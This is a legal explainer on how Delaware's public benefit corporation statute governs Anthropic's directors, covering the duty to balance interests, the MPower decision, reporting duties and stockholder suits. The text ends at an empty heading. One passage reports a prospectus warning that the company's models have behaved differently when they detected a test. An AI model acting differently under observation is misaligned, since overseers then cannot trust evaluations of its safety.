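# Delaware public benefit corporation law as it applies to Anthropic

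## What a public benefit corporation is and how Anthropic became one

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to people other than its stockholders, and whose directors must weigh that benefit when they run the business. Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, sets the rules for PBCs in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL). Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, has been a Delaware PBC since its founding in 2021. It first sold stock to the public in November 2026 and is far larger than any PBC that listed before it.

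### How an ordinary Delaware corporation works

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter binds the company and its directors. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and chooses the chief executive. Stockholders also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but leave other decisions to the board.

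Directors owe fiduciary duties because they manage the corporation on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for their own gain. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will rarely overturn a business decision by directors who met both duties, even if the decision turned out badly.

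Directors of an ordinary corporation therefore have a good deal of room to treat other people well. A board can raise wages or delay a risky product if it can connect the choice to the company's value over time, for example because staff will stay longer, customers will keep their trust, or the company will avoid lawsuits. The interests of workers, customers and the public count as means to the stockholders' benefit. A board would breach its duty if it openly sacrificed stockholders' money to help someone else without such a connection.

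As Anthropic observed when it announced its governance arrangements, stockholders also have the sole right to elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often take part of their pay in stock. The company noted that scholars still debate how far directors may serve other groups, but concluded that every important mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

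The limit is tightest when someone offers to buy the whole company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, but Musk's offer so far exceeded their advisers' estimate of the company's worth that refusing it would have breached their duties. In a cash sale, the old stockholders keep no share in the company's future, so directors cannot argue that putting other interests ahead of price will benefit them later. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would have had to consider more than the price.

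### What the 2013 statute added

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* created the PBC, effective August 1, 2013, by adding a short subchapter to the DGCL. Under section 361, a PBC remains subject to ordinary corporate law except where the subchapter imposes additional or different requirements. Anthropic's directors therefore still owe duties of care and loyalty, and its stockholders still vote and sue under the general rules unless one of the subchapter's eight sections changes them. The company is not a charity. It can issue stock and pay dividends, and, as Willison (2026) pointed out, it does not have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year, unlike a nonprofit.

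Section 362 of the current Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce at least one public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its managers must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter.

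Delaware law defines a public benefit broadly, as any good effect on some group of "persons, entities, communities or interests", including a reduction in harm to them. The statute lists eleven examples, including artistic, charitable, scientific and technological effects, but others can qualify. Benefits to stockholders as stockholders, such as a higher share price, do not count. A company whose product helps its customers could meet the definition without changing anything it does.

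The charter's heading must state that the company is a PBC, and its statement of purpose must identify at least one specific public benefit. The second requirement is more substantial, because an ordinary charter can describe the company's purpose as any lawful business, and most do. Anthropic meets the second requirement in Article III of its charter.

The original 2013 act required every PBC to include the words "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation of them in its name. Section 362(c) now makes this optional. A PBC that leaves the words out must notify people of its status before it issues stock to them, unless it sells the stock in a federally registered offering or already has a class of stock registered under the Securities Exchange Act. Those exceptions make sense because investors in registered securities receive disclosure by other routes. Anthropic never needed them because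 its charter name is "Anthropic, PBC". The "PBC" also replaces the "Inc." or "Corporation" otherwise expected in a Delaware company's name.

Section 364 also requires a PBC's stock certificates to state conspicuously that it is a PBC. If the company issues shares without paper certificates, the same statement must appear in the notice that Delaware law requires it to send to the registered owner. People who buy listed shares through a broker are usually not the registered owners, so most small investors in Anthropic will learn of its legal form from the prospectus or the company's name.

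Under section 368, the PBC subchapter does not change the law for other corporations, apart from a rule in section 363 about mergers with nonprofits. Without section 368, a lawyer could argue that Delaware, by creating a special form for companies that weigh outside interests, had forbidden other companies to consider them. The section also keeps a PBC's duties from applying to its business partners. When Nvidia, an ordinary Delaware corporation, bought Anthropic stock in November 2026, its directors' duties did not change.

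Being a PBC is different from being a certified "B Corp", though people often confuse the two. B Lab, a private nonprofit, certifies companies that meet its own social and environmental standards. Certification does not turn an ordinary corporation into a PBC, and a Delaware PBC does not need it, though Section 366 allows a company to require outside certification in its charter or bylaws. Anthropic's PBC status depends only on its charter, and no outside body had to approve its conduct before it became a PBC.

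### The purpose in Anthropic's charter

Anthropic has worded its public benefit in two ways. Willison compared certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In the earliest, from 2021, the company committed to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 replaced that ending with "the long term benefit of humanity". Stein-Perlman quoted the later wording from Article III of the certificate in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

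When Anthropic prepared to list, its stated purpose differed only in grammar from Article III. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company describes itself to US regulators and investors before a public offering, gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The revision dropped three named kinds of improvement and added a time horizon. A board that holds back a product now for the sake of safety later can cite the words "long term" in support, which it could not do under the 2021 text. "Benefit" also covers avoided harm more naturally than "improvement" does, although section 362 already counts a reduction of negative effects as a public benefit. The activity is still the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, and the beneficiary is still humanity as a whole.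 Both versions fall well within the statutory definition, and the directors have the same duty to balance under either.

This purpose is so broad that it rules out very little. Suppose the board must decide whether to release a powerful model this month. Releasing it might speed up medical research, while delaying would leave more time for testing. A director could sincerely defend either choice as responsible development for humanity's long-term benefit. The same is true of decisions about whether to sell to armed forces or publish a model's parameters. Abandoning AI for an unrelated business, or ignoring risk entirely, would conflict with the charter's wording. A permanent halt to development would also fit the wording poorly, even if directors believed it was best for humanity, because the charter describes the benefit as developing and maintaining the technology.

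Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted that people inside the industry are well placed to judge such questions. She told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members really believe their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in them might not ask how to measure public benefit. Her concern matters legally because the directors are the first to interpret the purpose, and the text gives them no standard for measuring it. A narrower promise, such as a fixed share of spending on safety research, would have been easier to check, but it might have become outdated because AI has changed so much since 2021.

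### Why Anthropic chose the form

In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and a conventional corporation. She said a PBC could issue stock to investors and sell products like any other company while being "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits", though the protection was not perfect. She gave the example of Anthropic holding back a future model, "Claude 7", because it was unsure the model was safe.

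She had put the point more strongly two years earlier. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), she said that if profit and benefit to the world ever came into conflict, the law ensured that the benefit would win. The statute does not go that far. It requires directors to balance the interests and ranks none of them first, so a board may decide in favor of safety and may also, in another case, decide in favor of revenue. (She noted in the same interview that she was not a lawyer.)

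Her example also overstates the contrast with an ordinary corporation, whose directors could also hold back an unsafe model by citing the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow a disaster. The PBC form matters more when that argument fails, for instance when the harm would fall on people who will never be customers and the delay would clearly cost stockholders money. Anthropic's board could then cite the harm itself as its reason for waiting, without having to find a business reason as an ordinary board would.

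In the same interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, emphasized expectations more than legal protection. He said the form lets investors and employees know in advance how the company intends to behave, so that nobody is surprised later. He thought this was especially useful in AI because the field is unusually prone to market externalities, which are the costs or benefits of a transaction to people who took no part in it.

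Anthropic developed that argument when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who elect some of its directors. It reasoned that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic expected AI to have externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to great gains in health, and thought laws and social norms had not caught up. PBC status gave its board the "legal latitude" to weigh such effects, for example when deciding whether to deploy a system. Anthropic also said that safety and commercial success support each other in most daily decisions, and that it was preparing for the extreme cases in which they might not.

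Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, give a similar account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They write that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. Becoming a PBC was the first step, but Anthropic did not think it was enough, because the form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. This matches the statute, under which only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement.

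### The 2026 listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed the S-1 publicly on October 26. According to the cover page, the company was a PBC and had to balance stockholders' financial interests against two other interests. The page also stated that the trust would generally elect a majority of the board, and that a single Class F share would give the founders' company 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

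Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The listing also made Anthropic subject to the lower ownership threshold that Delaware sets for stockholders of listed PBCs who want to sue over how directors balance competing interests. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, ranked the offering the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's.

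Early reports put the amount raised at $81 billion, which was the value at pricing of the 980 million shares in the offering. The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) gave the total as about $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing stockholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of Class N stock, which generally carries no vote, in a private sale at the same price. The two sales together raised about $119.5 billion.

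## The directors' duty to balance three interests

Section 365 of the DGCL requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, protects them if they decide in the right way, and limits their personal liability if they do not. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court for disputes about Delaware corporations, issued its first written decision explaining how these rules work.

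### The text of section 365

Section 365(a) of the current Delaware Code says that a PBC's board "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances the three interests named in section 362: stockholders' pecuniary interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in the charter. The word "shall" makes the duty mandatory, so a board may not leave out any of the three. But the subsection does not weight or rank them or set a minimum for any, so the board decides how much each one counts.

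Only the stockholders' "pecuniary", or financial, interests count on their side of the balance. An investor who bought Anthropic stock because she cares about AI safety gets no extra weight for that concern. The people materially affected could include Anthropic's employees and customers, workers whom Claude replaces, and victims of a cyberattack carried out with Claude's help. Their interests overlap with the charter's purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, but can also conflict with it. For example, a hospital may want a better model now, even though a slower release might be safer for humanity over several decades.

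Under Section 365(b), a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a Claude model could still sue Anthropic under other law, such as the law of negligence, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue its directors for balancing the three interests badly.

The rest of section 365(b) is the director safe harbor. The law treats a director as having satisfied her fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if her balancing decision meets three conditions:

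- She was informed.
- She was disinterested, meaning that she had no conflict of interest.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

None of these conditions requires the board to have struck the best balance, or even a good one. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the safe harbor as in effect a statutory business judgment rule. Judges created the ordinary business judgment rule, and they replace it with stricter tests in some settings, including sales of control. They have less freedom to set aside a rule that the legislature enacted.

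Section 365(c) first provides that a director's stock ownership alone creates no conflict of interest, unless it would also create one in an ordinary corporation. If owning stock were a conflict, most directors would fail the second condition whenever stockholders' money was at stake. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sit on Anthropic's board and own stock as co-founders, can vote on releasing a model even if the release might raise the share price. A director would still have a conflict if, for example, a merger paid her class of stock more than the others.

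Section 365(c) also affects what directors might have to pay. Section 102(b)(7) of the DGCL allows a charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 allows a company to indemnify directors who acted in good faith, which means covering their legal costs and some of the sums they owe. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith for the purposes of either section, unless the charter provides otherwise. Until 2020, a charter had to grant this protection expressly. If the company has an exculpation clause, such a director would pay no damages, though a court could still issue an order, for example to block a deal.

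### The MPower financing

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook applied section 365 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (July 29, 2026, case number 2025-0898-NAC). The defendants had asked him to dismiss the suit before trial, so he took the facts mainly from the complaint and assumed that its specific allegations were true.

MPower Financing, PBC lends international students money to attend college in the United States. By early 2025 it had lent more than $600 million but was short of cash. Its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million by January 31, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling stock.

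Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. The day before the deadline, the funds offered to lend another $20 million, with an option to convert the existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share. The final conversion price was $2.25, about a seventh of the $15.50 at which MPower had last raised money, in 2021. Conversion would increase the funds' stake to nearly 85%, leaving the other stockholders with about 15%.

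The board appointed a special committee of three directors with no conflict of interest. MPower's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote and its chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's two directors objected. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. It told Gordian to look for a similar amount of money with much less dilution of the other stockholders. Gordian gave other investors nine days to submit offers. According to the complaint, Gordian did not approach obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and it turned down a $20 million proposal from a group of existing stockholders. Holders of more than half of MPower's stock wrote to the board to object and demand a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote.

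Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the common stock then sued. They accused the committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties, and the two funds of aiding and abetting the breach.

### Why directors need not seek the highest price

In an ordinary corporation, the committee would have had to follow *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Courts also review such sales more closely than most business decisions, because a sale can tempt directors and their advisers to put their own interests first. This review, called enhanced scrutiny, tests whether the directors acted reasonably. The parties agreed that the MPower deal was a change of control but disagreed on whether *Revlon* applied to a PBC.

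Cook's answer depended on the difference between a standard of conduct, which is what directors must do, and a standard of review, which is the test a court uses to judge whether they did it. Earlier Delaware decisions had not made clear whether *Revlon* set a standard of conduct or a standard of review. Cook concluded that it does not bind the directors of a PBC as a standard of conduct. Section 365(a) requires them to balance price against other interests, so they cannot make price their only goal.

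Cook left open whether Delaware courts should still apply a form of enhanced scrutiny, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. Because a sale of control has equally large consequences in a PBC, a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues that suggested a compromise. A court could require directors to be reasonable in seeking the greatest total value from a sale, but defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public.

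If someone tried to buy Anthropic, it would matter a great deal which standard the court applied, and that question is still open. Under "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge would decide whether the board's balancing was reasonable. Under the safe harbor alone, the judge might ask only whether the directors had been so careless that they were close to reckless.

### Why the claims failed

Cook did not have to choose between those tests, because he thought the plaintiffs would lose under either. They had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed to meet one of the safe harbor's three conditions, but they conceded that its members were disinterested.

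The statute does not define "informed". Under the business judgment rule, directors fail to inform themselves properly only if they are grossly negligent, and the plaintiffs conceded that they had no facts to show this. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have needed to show only that the directors' efforts were unreasonable. But they criticized only the search for a better deal, which concerned stockholders' money, and did not allege that the committee had failed to learn about the other two interests.

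Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege that directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests", but the phrase is ambiguous. He may have meant that a complaint must address the balance as a whole, or that it must show a failure on all three interests. Under the second reading, a board could study two interests, ignore the third and keep its protection, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to balance all three.

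The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected the argument because it was not in their complaint and they offered no facts to support it. He noted that they could have demanded the company's books and records under section 220 of the DGCL but had chosen not to.

Cook interpreted the third condition as a test for corporate waste. Delaware courts rarely find waste, because it requires that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower received financing it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste, however bad the price might have been for the other stockholders.

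The claim against the funds failed too. Directors who meet the safe harbor's requirements have satisfied their duties, so there was no breach to aid. Exculpation, by contrast, protects directors from paying damages but does not erase the breach, so someone who helped them may still be liable. The safe harbor could therefore protect a company that bought Anthropic, or a bank that advised on the sale. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again.

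### What the opinion only suggested

Some of Cook's other remarks were not necessary to the result, so later courts are free to disagree with them. He said he would "almost certainly" have found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to overcome enhanced scrutiny. He also thought that the exculpation clause in MPower's charter and section 144 of the DGCL, as amended in 2025, would almost certainly have defeated the claim against the committee.

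The amended section 144 can protect transactions involving conflicts of interest if informed, disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Spotlight Delaware reported in March 2026 that the state's Supreme Court had upheld the legislation. Greco and Guarnera point out that section 144 also applies to ordinary corporations and may protect their sales of control from challenge. If courts follow Cook's suggestion, directors of ordinary corporations might become about as hard to sue over a sale as PBC directors. The PBC form would still allow directors to accept a lower price for the sake of other people.

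Cook also discussed whether directors who make no attempt to balance the three interests might be acting in bad faith. He thought it conceivable, but noted that section 365(c) seemed to rule out a finding of bad faith for directors without a conflict, at least for exculpation. He did not decide the point because the defendants had not relied on that section.

There was no sign of an appeal as of early December 2026. The decision is one trial judge's interpretation, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree in a later case.

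### A hypothetical decision to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic is ready to release a new model when its safety team reports that the model sometimes helps users plan cyberattacks. The board can delay the release by six weeks for more testing, at an expected cost of $2 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The delay would therefore cost about 12% of a quarter's revenue, but only about 0.13% of the $1.5 trillion at which the IPO valued Anthropic.

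The board first votes to delay. The directors are informed because, before voting, they read the safety evaluation, questioned the people who wrote it, and studied the cost to stockholders and the effect on customers waiting for the model. None has a conflict, since owning Anthropic stock does not count as one. The third condition is easy to meet because the company gets a better understanding of the risk, and time to reduce it, for its $2 billion. The safe harbor protects the directors even if the tests find nothing and a rival wins customers in the meantime.

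Now suppose the same directors read the same documents but release the model on time. They think the company's monitoring will catch most misuse, rival models already give similar help, and users will benefit from having the new model sooner. The directors are still informed and disinterested, and the decision is not waste because the company earns revenue from the release. The safe harbor protects this decision too, even if an attacker later uses the model and the directors turn out to have been wrong.

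The directors could lose the safe harbor if they knew that the safety evaluation existed but released the model without reading it or asking for a summary, because a court could find them grossly negligent and therefore not informed. The plaintiffs could answer Cook's objection to the MPower complaint by pointing out that the evaluation concerned both the people the model might harm and the charter's public benefit. Depending on how later courts read Cook's opinion, the plaintiffs might also have to show that the board had neglected stockholders' interests. A board that delayed the model without asking what the delay would cost could also be found uninformed and lose the safe harbor.

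The other two conditions can also fail. A director who owned a large stake in a rival might have a conflict of interest in voting for the delay, since the rival could gain from it. The board would commit waste if it spent the $2 billion for nothing in return, but it is hard to imagine a real safety decision that would do so.

Losing the safe harbor does not automatically make a director liable. The plaintiffs would still have to prove a breach of duty, and an exculpation clause could still protect directors without a conflict from paying damages. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, call such clauses customary. They also conclude that the safe harbor should give "significant protection and flexibility" to informed, disinterested boards that have a rational purpose. (Their firm, Wilson Sonsini,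 is listed as Anthropic's counsel on its registration statement.)

Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. Anthropic's board could do this whether it released or delayed the model. Good minutes would help the directors in court, but stockholders who obtained them would also see more clearly how the board weighed safety against revenue.

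### Whether the duty permits or compels

The example supports a common objection to PBCs, that the law lets directors care about the mission but does not require them to. Morley and colleagues write that the form "allows" Anthropic's board to pursue all three interests. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton used stronger language, writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" the interests (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

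The law requires directors to weigh the mission, but not to favor it in any particular decision. A board that released every model on schedule could comply if it considered the risks each time and had some sensible reason to go ahead. The duty might still affect some decisions, because directors who have to discuss a safety evaluation may change their minds. But if they have already decided that revenue matters more, the duty is unlikely to stop them from acting on that view.

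The weakness would matter most if safety became expensive. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's registration statement played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If the board became less willing to make them, section 365 would leave it a great deal of room to cut back.

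Defenders of the form can reply that permission is most valuable when investors are pressing for profit or a bidder offers a very high price, because directors who want to protect the mission then need a lawful reason to resist. Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter's board, which he thought could not protect its public forum by refusing Elon Musk's high offer. He told Ortutay that "the public benefit charter is trying to avoid" that situation. Cook's decision strengthens the argument, because a court has now agreed that PBC directors who sell control do not have to put price first.

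Gadinis's example slightly overstates the law. *Revlon* mainly governs directors who have already decided to sell control, and Delaware gives even ordinary boards some room to reject an offer and keep the company independent. PBC boards differ most clearly from ordinary ones when choosing between two buyers. An ordinary board selling for cash generally has to take the higher bid, while a PBC's board may take the lower one if it believes the lower bidder would run the company more responsibly.

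However, the same freedom would have allowed Twitter's board to accept Musk's offer if Twitter had been a PBC. Directors who considered the public forum and still chose the money could have relied on the safe harbor. The MPower case also shows that the safe harbor can protect directors without any inquiry into the mission. The committee won without having to show its deal was good for international students, because the plaintiffs challenged the terms for stockholders.

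Investor pressure is more likely than a takeover to test the directors' balancing duty at Anthropic. Few buyers could afford the company, and the founders' Class F share prevents a bidder from winning a general stockholder vote just by buying listed stock. Investors are more likely to object to a series of smaller decisions that reduce profit, such as delaying models, turning away customers and spending money on safety research. Section 365 lets the directors make those decisions for the sake of the mission, if they choose to.

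## Reports to stockholders and suits by stockholders

Stockholders need a way to check how Anthropic's directors use the broad freedom section 365 gives them, and the DGCL provides two. Section 366 entitles stockholders to a regular report on the public benefit, and section 367 lets some of them sue if they think the board has failed to balance the three interests. Anthropic's listing did not change the right to a report, but it made far more stockholders eligible to sue.

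### What the benefit statement must contain

Under section 366(a), the company must state in every notice of a stockholder meeting that it is a PBC. Section 366(b) requires it to give stockholders a benefit statement at least once every two years, describing how it has promoted the public benefit in its charter and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. The statement does not have to cover stockholders' financial interests, which a company's accounts already deal with.

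The Delaware Code requires the report to have four parts. The table gives an invented Anthropic entry for each part, continuing the example of a model that might help users plan cyberattacks.

| Required part | Hypothetical entry for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The objectives the board has set | Release no model that gives attackers substantial new help |
| The standards the board has adopted to measure progress | The share of test attacks in which outside testers get useful help from the model, with a limit of 1% |
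| Objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success | Of six models released in two years, five stayed under the limit and one reached 3% |
| An assessment of the company's success | The company mostly met its objective, and it now repeats the test after every major update |

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards used to measure the company's progress toward them. The directors in this example could have chosen to count published safety papers instead. That count would be objective and easy to report, but stockholders would learn little from it about whether attackers were using Claude. Section 366 also does not require a board to keep the same standards from one statement to the next, so the board could drop a measure after a bad result.

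Even a conscientious board would find progress toward Anthropic's purpose hard to measure. A report on the past two years cannot show directly whether the company has helped humanity in the long term, so the board has to use a more immediate proxy. Some proxies are easy to count but miss the main question. For example, Ortutay reported that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. A statement could give the exact amount transferred, but that figure would not show whether the company's models were safe.

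Section 366(c) lists three further duties that a PBC may adopt in its charter or bylaws, the company's internal rules:

- It may promise statements more often than every two years.
- It may promise to make them public.
- It may promise to use an outside standard, to obtain periodic certification from an outside body, or both.

A company that adopts none of these can send its statement to stockholders alone and assess its own performance. Requiring publication would now add little at Anthropic, because anyone can buy a share and a document sent to every stockholder of a listed company is unlikely to stay private. Requiring an outside standard would matter more, because it would limit the board's choice of measures. That requirement would be harder to remove from the charter than from the bylaws, since stockholders have to vote on most charter amendments, while many boards can change the bylaws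 by themselves.

### What Anthropic and other companies have reported

Searches in early December 2026 found no published benefit statement from Anthropic and no evidence that it had adopted any of the three optional duties. The cover page of its registration statement contains no promise about reporting. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it should have given its stockholders at least two statements before it listed. It was free to deliver them privately, so none of this means it has broken the law.

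Anthropic has published a good deal of other material that could supply the objectives and standards for a benefit statement. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, credited the company with issuing the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which tied safety tests to the capabilities of its models. Two rival labs adopted similar frameworks within months. He also thought Anthropic had explained its decisions clearly so far, including its choice in spring 2026 to withhold its Mythos model and then release it selectively.

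Gadinis was less satisfied with how Anthropic monitors and reports its failures. He argued that companies often suppress bad news, and that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did. He also pointed to three warnings in Anthropic's prospectus: the company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. All three weaken the factual part of a benefit statement, because a company cannot report failures it has not noticed. Gadinis added that Anthropic was working to develop an evaluator. Under the optional duty in section 366(c), the company could make its current practice of outside evaluation binding.

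Evidence from other companies suggests that a legal duty to report does not ensure that companies do so. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, examined roughly a hundred benefit corporations, other states' equivalent of PBCs, and found that fewer than one in ten had produced the report that state law required. Many of those companies were small and new, and a listed company with a large legal department is much less likely to forget. Murray could check because most of those states require a public report every year, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a private Delaware PBC has sent its stockholders a report.

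### Who may sue under section 367

A stockholder who concludes from a benefit statement that the board has neglected the mission may want to sue, but section 367 restricts "any action to enforce the balancing requirement" of section 365(a). This restriction covers both derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the corporation's behalf, and suits over a stockholder's own injury, so a plaintiff cannot avoid it by relabeling the claim.

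The plaintiffs, alone or together, must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file the suit. If the company's shares are listed on a national securities exchange, the minimum is either 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. The MPower plaintiffs met the threshold because they held nearly 30% of the common stock of an unlisted company.

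The 2% test would have kept almost every Anthropic stockholder from suing alone before November 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's May funding round valued it at $965 billion, including the $65 billion it raised. A 2% stake was therefore worth roughly $19.3 billion. The figure is approximate because the test counts shares, and one class of stock can be worth more than another. An investor who owned nothing before the round would have had to supply almost 30% of the new money to sue alone.

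Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough to bring such a suit. At the offering price of $83, that is 24,097 shares, or about one in every 47,000 of the shares that Anthropic and its selling stockholders sold in the IPO. Fewer shares are needed when the price rises. The stock closed its first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On December 4 it reached a new high of $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. New York time, according to a brief Chinese market report (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

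| Share price | Shares worth $2 million |
|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price) | 24,097 |
| $97 (approximate first-day close) | about 20,600 |
| $124.17 (high on December 4) | 16,107 |
| $114.44 (9:47 a.m. on December 4) | 17,477 |

The last two rows differ by 1,370 shares, although they are only minutes of trading apart. Section 367 does not specify which price on the filing date determines market value, so a group close to the threshold would be safer owning some extra stock. A fall in the price after the filing date should not matter, because the threshold applies only on that date.

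The 2% test is easier to meet than the $2 million test only for a listed company worth less than $100 million. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion, or 15,000 times the $2 million in stock that its stockholders now need to sue.

### The other rules a plaintiff must satisfy

Plaintiffs suing under section 367 must still meet the ordinary rules for derivative suits, including section 327 of the DGCL, which section 367 cites. Under section 327, a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision she is challenging, unless she received the stock later by operation of law, such as through an inheritance. People who first bought Anthropic stock in the IPO therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over a model the company released in the summer.

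Section 327 requires a plaintiff to have owned some stock at the time of the board's decision, while section 367 requires $2 million worth at the time of the suit. On a plain reading, someone who owned ten shares when the board acted could later buy enough to reach $2 million and then sue, though a court might object to stock bought only to bring the suit.

Because a derivative claim belongs to the corporation, the Court of Chancery's rules also require stockholders either to demand that the board bring it or to give specific reasons why a demand would be futile. Boards seldom agree to sue their own members, and courts usually respect a refusal. Under a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court decision, *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg*, a demand is futile if at least half of the directors are unable to consider it impartially. A director may be unable to do so because she gained a material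 personal benefit from the challenged decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or is not independent of someone in either position.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, so if all are filled, the plaintiffs would have to disqualify four directors. The director safe harbor and any exculpation clause would make it hard to show that directors are likely to be liable. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if there were a serious conflict of interest on the board.

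Plaintiffs can avoid the demand requirement if their claim is direct, meaning that the stockholders themselves suffered the harm and would receive the remedy. A claim that the board neglected humanity's long-term benefit is not clearly direct or derivative. If the board released a dangerous model to increase revenue, the public might suffer while the company and its stockholders made money. The plaintiffs would probably seek an order changing the board's conduct rather than damages, but Delaware courts have not settled how to classify such a suit.

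Stockholders need evidence to plead these claims. Section 220 of the DGCL lets them inspect a company's books and records, but the 2025 legislation that rewrote section 144 also narrowed this right. Stockholders can now generally obtain a fixed list of formal documents, including board minutes, materials that directors received in connection with the board's actions, and communications that the company sent to all stockholders in the past three years. They can seldom get emails if the formal records exist. They must also describe a proper purpose with reasonable particularity, and the documents they request must relate specifically to that purpose.

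In a dispute about a model release, the formal records might be enough, since minutes and board papers would show whether the directors had seen the safety evaluation. Section 220 has no ownership threshold, so the owner of a single share could ask for Anthropic's recent benefit statements. However, Delaware courts have refused inspection to stockholders who wanted records only to prepare a suit they had no standing to bring. A small stockholder would do better to join a group that owns enough stock to sue, or to have another legitimate reason for asking.

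### Who cannot sue

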